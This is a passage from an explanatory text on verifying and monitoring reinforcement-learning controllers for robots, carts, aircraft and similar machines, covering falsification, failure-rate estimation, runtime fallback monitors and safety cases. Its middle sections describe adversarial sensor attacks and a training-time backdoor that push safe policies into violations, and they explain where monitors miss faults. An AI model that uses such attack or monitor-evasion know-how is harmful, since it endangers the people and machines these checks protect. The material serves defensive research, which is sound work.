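As in the fusion trials, these figures apply only to the conditions tested, so seventy grasps of one cup under one lamp are weak evidence about grasping other cups.

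As policies improve, their failures soon become too rare to measure with hardware tests. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) puts the failure rate of one policy for the Go2, a small four-legged robot, at about 3.6 in 10,000. At that rate, one failure would be expected in about 2,800 runs, and a hundred in about 280,000. There is a 98% chance that fifty runs on a real robot would include no failures.

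### Searching for a failure

Falsification searches for a run that breaks a requirement, instead of relying on random trials. The engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities should behave over time. A program then computes each run's robustness, a number that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) lists the rules for computing robustness.

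| Requirement | Robustness |
| --- | --- |
| $f(x) < d$ | $d - f(x)$ |
| Not A | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A | The smallest value of A during the run |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A during the run |

For the cart, "always $p < 10$" becomes

$$\rho = \min_t\,(10 - p_t),$$

the closest the cart comes to the wall. An optimiser changes the starting state or the disturbances to push $\rho$ below zero.

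For example, suppose the cart's controller is $u = (9-p) - 2v$, acting continuously within the ±2 m/s² limits. The cart starts at 9 m, and the optimiser chooses its starting speed between 0 and 2 m/s.

| Starting speed | Furthest position | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 m/s | 9.37 m | 0.63 |
| 1.50 m/s | 9.62 m | 0.38 |
| 1.99 m/s | 10.01 m | −0.01 |

From 1.99 m/s, full braking would have stopped the cart 1 cm short of the wall, so the controller is at fault. Less than 1% of the speeds in the range lead to a crash. Random testing would need about 120 runs on average to find a crash, but a search that moves toward lower robustness needs only a few.

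The search works less well when a requirement combines quantities with different scales, such as a distance in metres and a motor temperature in degrees. If a typical run has margins of 1 m and 20 degrees, the combined robustness is the smaller number, 1, and it doesn't change as the motor heats up until the temperature margin falls below one degree. Engineers therefore rescale the margins before combining them.

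A search that finds no failure doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the optimiser's runs are not a random sample and may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

### The most likely failure

A program that can choose any disturbance will nearly always find a failure, if only by inventing a hurricane. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. With $E$ as the set of failure states, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as, in the notation used here,

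$$\max_{w_0,\dots,w_t} P(x_0,w_0,\dots,x_t,w_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_t \in E.$$

A second reinforcement learning program can search for likely failures. At each step it picks a disturbance, and the simulator returns the probability of that step and whether the simulated system has failed. The program's return is highest when it reaches a failure through likely steps.

Suppose gusts on the cart follow a normal distribution, and the cart hits the wall once the gusts add up to five standard deviations. A single gust of that size would be enough, and so would 25 gusts of a fifth of a standard deviation each. The 25 small gusts are about 160,000 times as probable as the single large one, so the search would return a light, steady wind. *AST-SafeSec* applies the same kind of search to a simulated self-driving car whose sensors can be affected by both random faults and malicious interference.

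### Estimating how often failures happen

The most likely failure may be one of thousands, so its probability is not the failure rate. Importance sampling, which off-policy evaluation applies to logs, can estimate the whole rate. Here the engineer can choose the distribution $q$ that the runs $\tau$ come from, so that failures are common, and the weights correct for the difference from the true distribution $p$:

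$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

Suppose the cart fails only if a gust exceeds four standard deviations, which happens in 3.2 of every 100,000 runs. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 3.2 million ordinary runs. If the program instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on four standard deviations, half the runs fail. To correct for the changed distribution, a run with a gust of $z$ standard deviations gets the weight $e^{8-4z}$, which is 0.00034 at $z = 4$. About 450 weighted runs give the same precision.

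Sampling from $q$ may miss a kind of failure. If an equally strong gust from the other side also made the cart fail, this program would almost never draw one. Its estimate would be half the true rate, and its results would not show the error.

Choosing $q$ by hand is difficult for long runs because the weights multiply from step to step. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train neural networks to choose the distribution of disturbances based on the current state. Few early runs fail, so near misses count as partial failures during training. The method needs only simulated runs and no knowledge of the controller's internals.

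They tested it on four simulated systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000. The table shows the average error in the estimated failure rate over ten estimates, each from 50,000 runs. The cross-entropy method also adapts its disturbances, but without using the state.

| System | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 81% | 53% | 6% |
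| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs in ordinary sampling, so ordinary sampling would need roughly 9 to 180 times as many runs to match the state-dependent method. The smallest errors are approximate because Delecki and colleagues estimated the true failure rates from 10 million ordinary runs, and those estimates have a standard error of 4 to 7%.

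On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method pushed in only one direction and found only one of the two ways to fall. Its estimates were about 54% too low on average and varied little between repeats, so repeating them would not have exposed the error. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* reduces this risk by mixing in other scenarios, so that each has some chance of being selected. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds confidence bounds that hold for a limited number of simulations.

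### Statistical verification before deployment

In their August 2026 paper, Curcio and colleagues combine training and statistical testing in one loop:

1. From a linear model of the plant, the program computes a simple controller and an ellipsoidal region of starting states in which that controller is safe, provided the model is right.
2. It trains a neural policy on scenarios from that region, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. Training uses an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the weights and moves them towards the changes that score well.
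3. It tests the policy on new scenarios. Any that fail join the training set, and training resumes.
4. Once the policy passes, the program enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the process until no axis can grow further.

The resulting claim, with 99% confidence, is

$$\Pr\big(\text{the policy breaks a limit or misses its minimum return}\big) \le 0.01,$$

where the probability is over scenarios drawn from the final region. Since $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01, a run of 459 scenarios without a failure is enough to support it.

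The final region was 6.14 times as large as the starting one for a pole on a cart and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, as the paper's objective suggests, the region grew by an average of 57% along each axis in both cases, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because it has twelve state variables and the cart has four. Policies trained with soft actor-critic and three safety-oriented variants broke the limits in 2.6% to 54% of scenarios, but the new method used roughly 400 to 3,000 times as many processor-core hours.

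The bound relies on the simulator's assumptions that starting states are equally likely anywhere in the region, disturbances follow its noise model, and the plant moves as simulated. A policy that fails only in the outermost 0.1% of the region has a 63% chance of passing 459 tests, and under these assumptions its failure rate is indeed below 1%. But a machine that always starts in that outer layer would fail every time.

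The 99% confidence applies to a single round of testing. If developers test 20 policies that all fail slightly more often than the bound allows, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%, unless they make each test stricter.

Curcio and colleagues then tested the final policies on real hardware. A large fan made the simple linear controller fail on the quadrotor, while the policy trained with noise kept tracking its targets. Policies from the first stage of the loop, which had passed the same kind of test on the smaller region, did worse. The first-stage policy trained without noise couldn't stabilise the cart and pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy finished its course in a second, more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from two machines and two stages of training.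 They leave tighter links to real-world guarantees for future work.

### Attacks on safe policies

An attacker chooses disturbances rather than drawing them at random. They might interfere slightly with a sensor, send false measurements or commands over the network connecting sensors to actuators, or arrange for the machine to encounter ice or be shoved at the worst moment.

Even a small error can matter if it is always in the harmful direction. Suppose the cart's position sensor reads 0.2 m too low. If the cart is moving at 4 m/s and the controller starts full braking when the sensor reads 6 m, the cart is already at 6.2 m and hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. A safety filter that uses the same reading also brakes too late, unless its margin allows for an error of that size.

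*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) showed that even optimal policies for constrained problems are vulnerable to false observations. One of the paper's strongest attacks raises the policy's reward. Speed and safety often conflict, and a policy that earns as much reward as its safety limit allows is already close to that limit. An attack that makes it go faster can push it past the limit while its performance looks normal.

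Jiang and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, using robustness as the reward. Their attack changes each observation within a fixed range and does not make progress towards the goal look worse. The table shows how many of 500 runs broke a safety limit. The column headings give the largest permitted change and whether the attacker knew both the policy and the plant's equations.

| Task | No attack | 0.01, both known | 0.15, both known | 0.15, neither known |
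| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot among hazards | under 2% | 5.6% | 74.6% | 38.6% |
| Car on a circular track | under 2% | 23.2% | 90.4% | 19.2% |
| Electric motor | under 1% | 18.8% | 46.0% | 22.4% |
| Bicycle model | under 1% | 18.4% | 46.2% | 28.8% |

Constrained training did not prevent this. On the first two tasks, policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and two similar methods broke the limits in 55 to 80% of runs under the strongest attack. These worst-case figures don't show how the policies would cope with ordinary sensor noise, because Jiang and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks, not with random errors of the same size. Whether a change of 0.15 is small also depends on the sensor.

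On these tasks, attacks that merely reduced the reward caused fewer violations. The order reversed for a pole on a cart, where a lower reward usually means that the pole is falling. With changes of up to 0.02, no attack succeeded. At 0.03, one reward-lowering attack made every run fail, while Jiang and colleagues' own method made 46% fail. A policy that survives one attack may therefore fail under another, and a small increase in the error can cause many more failures.

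Attackers may need little inside knowledge. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) used examples of normal, safe behaviour to cause violations in controllers whose internals the attacker could not see, including one on a real mobile robot. In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Fan, Jiang and colleagues first infer the safety limits, then pick the critical moments to interfere. Jiang, Liu and Kong demonstrate in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attacker can also act earlier, by tampering with training so that the finished policy contains hidden unsafe behaviour.

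### Attacks on legged robots

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network as an adversary to make the ANYmal robot fall. They rewarded it for making the robot tilt, shake and use excessive torque. They also limited how quickly its disturbances could change, because without a limit it switched between extremes, which real errors seldom do.

One study first tested a simple walking policy in simulation, with pushes of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary, limited to pushes of the same maximum size, made the robot fall every time. These results are compatible because 1,000 trials without a fall put the failure rate below about 0.3% only for random pushes. For example, if a fall required pushes on 20 consecutive steps, each in the correct one of two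 directions, random pushes would cause it about once in a million attempts.

People were not much better at finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. Their average times ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds, while the adversary averaged 1.38 seconds even when restricted to five changes a second to make the comparison fairer.

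The second target was a much stronger policy that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest. The adversary could alter the speed commands, add up to 3° of error to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 N to the feet. None of these alone made the robot fall, but any two together did, so testing each disturbance separately would have missed the problem.

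In an earlier simulation study, *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022), small changes to the joint torques also affected robots differently, making a four-legged model fall but not a humanoid one.

### How far adversarial training helps

The most direct defence is to include attacks in training. Shi and colleagues trained the stronger policy further in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries could no longer make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Average speed-tracking error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains. The original policy quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard or a soft mattress, but the retrained one coped with both. Shi and colleagues warn that too many attacks in training can make a policy overcautious.

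A policy trained with random pushes, a form of domain randomisation, withstood larger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary could still topple the robot. Adding learned attacks to the policy's training further increased the force needed to do so.

However, such training mainly protects against attacks like those it includes. In one experiment, the first adversary could push the robot to only one side while it ran the simple policy. After the policy was trained further against those pushes, a new adversary that could push to either side made the robot fall by pushing it the other way. The stronger policy's success against new adversaries is better evidence of robustness, but only to the kinds and sizes of disturbance that Shi and colleagues allowed.

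*TCRL* (2026) is aimed at attacks whose errors are linked from one step to the next. It trains a constrained policy using an estimate of the policy's worst-case safety cost. Jiang and colleagues suggest adversarial training, formal verification and hiding the policy's gradients, but tested none of them. Hiding the gradients could only be a partial defence, because their attack still broke the limits in 19 to 39% of runs when it had no access to the policy.

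### Whether simulated failures are real

Nearly all these searches run in simulation, and a common objection is that the simulator's errors carry over into the results. A search may find a failure that could not happen on the real machine, or miss a real one that the simulator cannot reproduce.

Paired trials, in simulation and on hardware, are the best way to check for spurious failures. Shi and colleagues replayed their adversary's attacks on a real ANYmal on flat ground, using false orientation readings and speed commands but no pushes. With orientation errors of up to 2°, the robot stayed upright in simulation and in reality. With errors of up to 3°, it lost its balance in both, and the researchers stopped the real test early to protect the hardware. Motion capture showed that on ordinary indoor floors the robot's estimate of its orientation was sometimes wrong by almost 3°. Errors of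 that size therefore occur without an attacker, but to make the robot lose its balance they would also have to come at the wrong moments and coincide with bad commands.

Testing one robot on flat ground can't establish how often simulated failures also happen in reality, but the result shows that some do. An engineer can check a suspected failure with a few careful trials, since the search has found the conditions that cause it.

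Success in simulation is harder to confirm. The humanoid variant in *Hiking in the Wild*, for example, nearly always crossed the simulated gap but usually failed at the real one. NVIDIA warns that if developers train and test a camera-based policy on images from the same simulator, the policy may score well only because it has memorised the setting.

More simulated runs can make a failure estimate more precise, but they can't correct for an effect the simulator leaves out. Suppose importance sampling puts a policy's failure rate at 1 in 100,000, but the simulator omits a floor vibration that makes the real machine fail once in 1,000 runs. The true rate is then about 100 times the estimate. To show from real trials alone that a machine fails no more than once in 100,000 runs, engineers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

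## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Tests and proofs miss some failures, so engineers also plan for the policy to fail in operation. The Simplex architecture pairs the learned policy with a simpler, trusted fallback controller. A monitor checks the physical system at every step and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still recover the system. Unlike a safety filter, which corrects individual commands, the fallback takes over completely and usually keeps control for some time.

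Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can change the policy without verifying the protection again, as they can with a filter. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

### How the switch works

The engineer first determines the fallback's recoverable region, which consists of the states from which it can bring the plant to safety without breaking a limit. Each control step then runs as follows:

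1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the plant would reach by the next check under that command.
3. If the predicted state lies in the recoverable region, the plant carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over at once, from the current state.
5. The fallback keeps control until the plant meets a release condition.

The current state is recoverable because the monitor approved it one step earlier. The fallback therefore never takes over too late, provided the run starts in the recoverable region and the predictions are accurate.

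For the cart, the fallback can be full braking. At 4 m/s it has to start by 6 m, well before the limit at 10 m, and any delay moves that point back. Let $d$ be the total time from the measurement to the moment the brakes respond. In the worst case, the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout. The cart then travels $vd + d^2$ metres and reaches a speed of $v + 2d$, so it can stop in time only if

$$p + \frac{v^2}{4} + 2vd + 2d^2 \le 10.$$

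| Total delay | Latest position for the switch at 4 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | 6.00 m |
| 0.1 s | 5.18 m |
| 0.3 s | 3.42 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.50 m |

The delay includes the age of the sensor reading, the wait for the next check, the computing time and the lag in the brakes. It adds about twice the distance that the cart would cover in that time at constant speed to the stopping distance, because the brakes must also remove the speed gained during the delay.

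An overcautious estimate of the recoverable region is also a problem, because it makes the monitor override the policy unnecessarily. For example, the Lyapunov certificate for the controller $u = (9-p) - 2v$ covers a cart at rest only if it is within 0.54 m of the target. If this controller were the fallback, a monitor that relied on the certificate would almost never leave the policy in control.

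### Tests on a pendulum and a wheeled robot

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) protected a small neural policy on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. They had trained the policy in simulation, rewarding it for every step the pole stayed up. The fallback was a linear controller, and an ellipsoid $x^\top P x < 1$ approximated the region from which it could recover. The monitor evaluated $x^\top P x$ every 2 ms. After a hard push, the policy drove the pendulum towards instability, the fallback brought it back, and the policy resumed control.

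To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction step. They acknowledge that one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region. This never happened in their tests, and the ellipsoid was probably much smaller than the true recoverable region.

The monitor also checked that the network was still delivering fresh commands. The network ran under Linux, whose timing is hard to predict, while the monitor and the fallback controller ran in an isolated part of the same chip. The network's slowest response in 10,000 samples took 3.98 ms, just within the 4 ms control period.

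Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how early a monitor must switch to the fallback controller on a wheeled robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. The fallback was a conventional path follower that used one of two settings, or both in turn. They computed its recoverable regions in advance for different path curvatures, and the monitor selected the regions that matched the path ahead. They reversed the main controller's steering to imitate a faulty policy.

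Looking one 50 ms step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs of a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, but it did not do so on the real robot. The table adds up the results for three versions of the fallback and three path curvatures.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations | Largest deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
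| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations assume that the robot reaches any commanded speed and turning rate instantly, without wheel slip or motor lag. A longer look-ahead compensates for this by triggering the switch earlier, but engineers have to find the right value by experiment. Even after 70 interventions without a violation, the failure rate could still be about 4% per intervention.

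Jäger and colleagues also protected a neural network on an outdoor track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. The network had learned by imitating a human driver, not by reinforcement learning. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 m from its path. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track.

### When to hand control back

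Hobbs and colleagues call a design unlatched if the policy regains control as soon as the plant is back in the recoverable region. Such a design can cause chattering, as a safety filter can. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until the plant meets a separate release condition. On the pendulum, the fallback took over when $x^\top P x$ reached 1 and returned control only when the value fell below 0.1.

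The fallback must be able to meet the release condition. Suppose the cart's fallback takes over with 0.1 m to spare, and the policy may resume once there is 1 m to spare. Full braking leaves the margin at 0.1 m until the cart stops at 9.9 m. A fallback that can only brake would keep control forever, so the cart's fallback must also be able to reverse to 9 m.

Alternating between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Suppose one controller takes a plant from state $(a, b)$ to $(2b, 0)$ in one step, and the other takes it to $(0, 2a)$. Either controller alone brings the state to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, the state can go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ to $(4, 0)$ and keep growing. Jäger and colleagues avoid this by returning control only inside a small region around the target where a shared Lyapunov function applies. All three of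 their violations at a look-ahead of 0.5 s occurred when the version with two fallback settings was switching to the faster one.

Other designs try to make interventions shorter or rarer. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes a fallback that restores safety quickly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, which passes some information from the fallback to the policy to reduce unnecessary switches.

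### What a monitor can check

Checking the plant's state against the recoverable region works only if the model used to compute that region is still correct. A second monitor can test the model by comparing predicted with measured motion. If the cart brakes fully for half a second and loses 0.75 m/s instead of the predicted 1 m/s, its brakes are worn and the region is too large. But this monitor can't detect worn brakes until the cart brakes, so the cart should test them early in each run, far from the wall.

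Another monitor can check for inputs unlike those in the training data. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$, where $z$ is the input and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training inputs. Suppose the cart usually slowed down near the wall in training, and position and speed had a correlation of −0.9. If the position is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the speed is 1.5 below its mean, the score is 2.4. If both are 1.5 above, the score is 45, although neither value is unusual by itself.

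A monitor that checks only whether inputs are familiar can raise false alarms and miss real faults, such as a stuck sensor that reports an ordinary value. It can also miss a change in a condition that the input omits. On DIII-D, for example, stronger heating moved the plasma towards the wall, but heating power was not an input to the policy. Checking the operating domain therefore requires separate measurements, such as the cart's load or the slope of its track. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that a camera-based component should also report "unknown" when its operating assumptions fail, so that the monitor can respond.

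A command can also become outdated after the monitor has approved it. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) studied industrial cells in which an operator pauses the line while a command is on its way. When the check used a copy of the plant's state, it missed pauses that arrived between a few and more than 100 ms after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state, in the same cycle that executed the command, caught these pauses.

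### Setting an alarm threshold with conformal prediction

Many monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data, without assuming a particular probability distribution. Suppose engineers record $n$ normal runs of the cart and note the largest gap between predicted and measured speed in each. They sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

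$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. The method assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so at most 5% of normal runs cause a false alarm.

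Feedback can break exchangeability. Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each command affects the next state. Using one score per run avoids this problem, but all the runs must still come from the same closed loop. If engineers calibrate the threshold with a cautious policy and then deploy a faster one, the cart enters states where the model's errors may be larger.

The 5% limit holds only for the first false alarm, because a monitored run is the same as an unmonitored one until the first alarm. Once the fallback has taken over and handed control back, the cart may be in states that no recorded run reached, so the limit doesn't cover later alarms.

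The calculation doesn't limit missed alarms either. To keep the miss rate at 5%, engineers would have to calibrate a second threshold on at least 19 runs that ended in a violation.

### Estimating risk with robust Markov models

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps when sensors reveal the plant's state only imperfectly. The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, in which the plant moves between unseen states and each state produces noisy observations. The model represents each transition probability as an interval, which narrows with more simulated runs. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with the observations and the intervals. For example, if limited data put the risk between 10% and 30%, the monitor reports 30%, which triggers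 an alarm set at 20%, whereas a single estimate of 15% would not.

The learning program collects extra runs where the estimated risk is most uncertain. If the complete set of states and possible transitions is known, the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the program collects more data.

Skurka and colleagues compared the result with an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities but sees the same noisy observations. Their simulated tasks included an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, a robot avoiding another robot, and a game of snakes and ladders. They report curves over all alarm thresholds, not a single error rate:

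- **Missed alarms:** The robust monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal one at every threshold, except on a version of the game with some state variables hidden.
- **False alarms:** Their rate stayed close to that of the ideal monitor.

These results exclude the two largest tasks. On one, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal, and the other didn't finish within 12 hours.

Ordinary hidden Markov models, which use single estimates instead of intervals, underestimated the risk in almost half of the test sequences on one robot task. A conformal monitor was also inaccurate, which Skurka and colleagues attribute to its design for systems without random motion. The robust monitor was slow, taking 20 ms per estimate on a medium-sized task, which is the entire control period of a machine that acts 50 times a second. The tests did not include a physical machine.

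### Aircraft and spacecraft

The best-documented example in flight is Auto GCAS, a system that protects the F-16 from ground collisions caused by its human pilot's errors. It predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

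According to Hobbs and colleagues, preventing collisions came third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The developers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to, and concluded from these flights that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not annoy an alert pilot.

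Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over at any time. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the safety pilots did not have to intervene during the mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

Tests in space have been shorter. In May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory ran a reinforcement learning policy on Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. On 30 October 2025, a learned controller from the University of Würzburg turned the small satellite InnoCube to a new orientation during a nine-minute test.

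### Plants that cannot simply stop

The cart can stop and wait, but many systems cannot safely do so. Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe circling paths as a fallback for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. The pendulum's fallback has to keep balancing the pole. In a tokamak, the fallback must hold the plasma in position while lowering its current, because cutting the coil power could cause a disruption.

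A fallback of this kind needs working sensors, computers and actuators, so a fault in any of them can disable both the policy and the fallback. On the pendulum, both controllers relied on the same two angle sensors. Isolating the software protected the fallback from a crash in Linux but not from a false angle reading.

A walking humanoid is harder still because it falls if it freezes mid-stride. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, a small lean doubles about every 0.2 s. The fallback could be a slower gait or a controlled fall that protects the hardware. But nobody can compute exactly which running states a slower gait can recover from, so engineers must estimate the switching point from trials.

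Human operators are a poor fallback for such machines because they react too slowly. Suppose an operator needs 2 s to understand an alarm and press the brake. A cart coasting at 4 m/s travels 8 m in that time and needs another 4 m to stop, so the alarm would have to come 12 m before the wall, but the track is only 10 m long. The plasma in the TCV experiment needed a correction within a millisecond. The automatic fallback therefore has to act first and keep the system safe until the operator is ready to find out what went wrong and decide whether the policy may resume.

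## Safety cases, standards and law

Filters, proofs, tests and fallback controllers each protect a machine from some failures, provided certain assumptions hold. Someone still has to decide whether the whole machine is safe enough to use, and a safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given operating domain, which is the stated range of conditions the claim covers.

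### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that the cart will not hit the wall while it carries loads of up to 50 kg on a level track. An argument divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it: the filter brakes early enough, the brakes are strong enough, and the sensors are accurate enough. It keeps dividing them until a proof, test record or maintenance log can support each claim directly. Every step also relies on assumptions, and writing them down lets a reviewer ask what happens if one is false.

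*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a six-stage process for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Developers gather evidence while they build the component and fit it into reusable argument patterns. If a check fails, they may have to return to an earlier stage. AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so its argument forms only part of the full safety case.

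AMLAS suits supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

### AMLAS-RL on a delivery vehicle

The example is a wheeled vehicle in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator. It must carry goods to a destination before its energy runs out after 250 time steps, while avoiding an obstacle and spending as little time as possible in eight unsafe zones. The positions of the vehicle and all these objects are random on each mission.

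Stage 1 sets the safety requirements. A hazard study found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk, and that retrieving a damaged vehicle would endanger operators. Imrie and colleagues therefore required the vehicle to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. These limits are loose, since a vehicle running ten missions a day could hit the obstacle once a day and still comply.

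Stage 2 translates the system's requirements into requirements for the learned component. For an image classifier, these might be acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. Here the policy has full control of the wheels, so the system's requirements apply to it unchanged.

Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL produces plans for training, internal testing and verification, instead of the data sets it produces in supervised learning. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the policy, so they can't tune the policy to pass verification.

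In Stage 4 the developers train the policy with an actor-critic method. The reward increases with progress towards the goal and falls by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. The policy turns 48 range readings into two wheel speeds. It has no reading of the remaining energy, so it can't respond when energy runs low. In about a third of the developers' 1,000 tests, the vehicle ran out of energy before it reached the goal or crashed.

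In Stage 5 the verification team ran 500 missions with random starts and 250 that started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 runs to estimate a simplified Markov model of the vehicle and computed the mission results from that model.

| Measure | Required | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Markov model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
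| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the policy missed the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to Stage 3, so the policy never reached Stage 6, which tests it as part of the whole delivery system. Stage 6 also includes logging the sequences of steps that lead to errors, because a single bad command rarely explains a failure in a feedback loop.

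The separate verification plan worked, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, while the tests measured an average, which can be within the limit even when many missions exceed it. The 602 successes in 1,000 tests also do not establish a success rate of at least 60%, since a policy with a true rate of 59% would pass the same test about 27% of the time.

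The formulas for the Markov model also contain what is probably a misprint. Imrie and colleagues number a collision as outcome 2 and reaching the goal as outcome 3, but their printed requirements swap the two. Read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions, although the reported results fit the intended meaning. A model checker only checks the model against the formula it is given, even if that formula is wrong, so a safety case also needs evidence that someone has compared each formula with the requirement it represents.

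### Where reinforcement learning strains the method

Under AMLAS, engineers assess whether training data are relevant to the operating domain, accurate, balanced and complete. For a camera that works day and night, they can count the night images before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the data do not exist before training, because the policy's actions determine which states it visits. A vehicle that soon learns to keep away from obstacles collects little further data near them, where mistakes are most serious. Placing the obstacles at random during training does not prevent this.

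The reward adds to the difficulty because developers write it in Stage 4, but it influences the data they must justify in Stage 3. If they raised the collision penalty from 10 to 100, the vehicle would probably keep further from the obstacle and collect even less data near it. The earlier justification might then no longer describe the data used. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between the stages and leave it to future work.

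Developers can partly address this by recording which states the policy visited during training and starting extra runs in those it rarely or never reached. They would need to repeat the analysis after every change to the reward. If they took the starting states for the extra runs from the verification plan, the verification team would need new tests.

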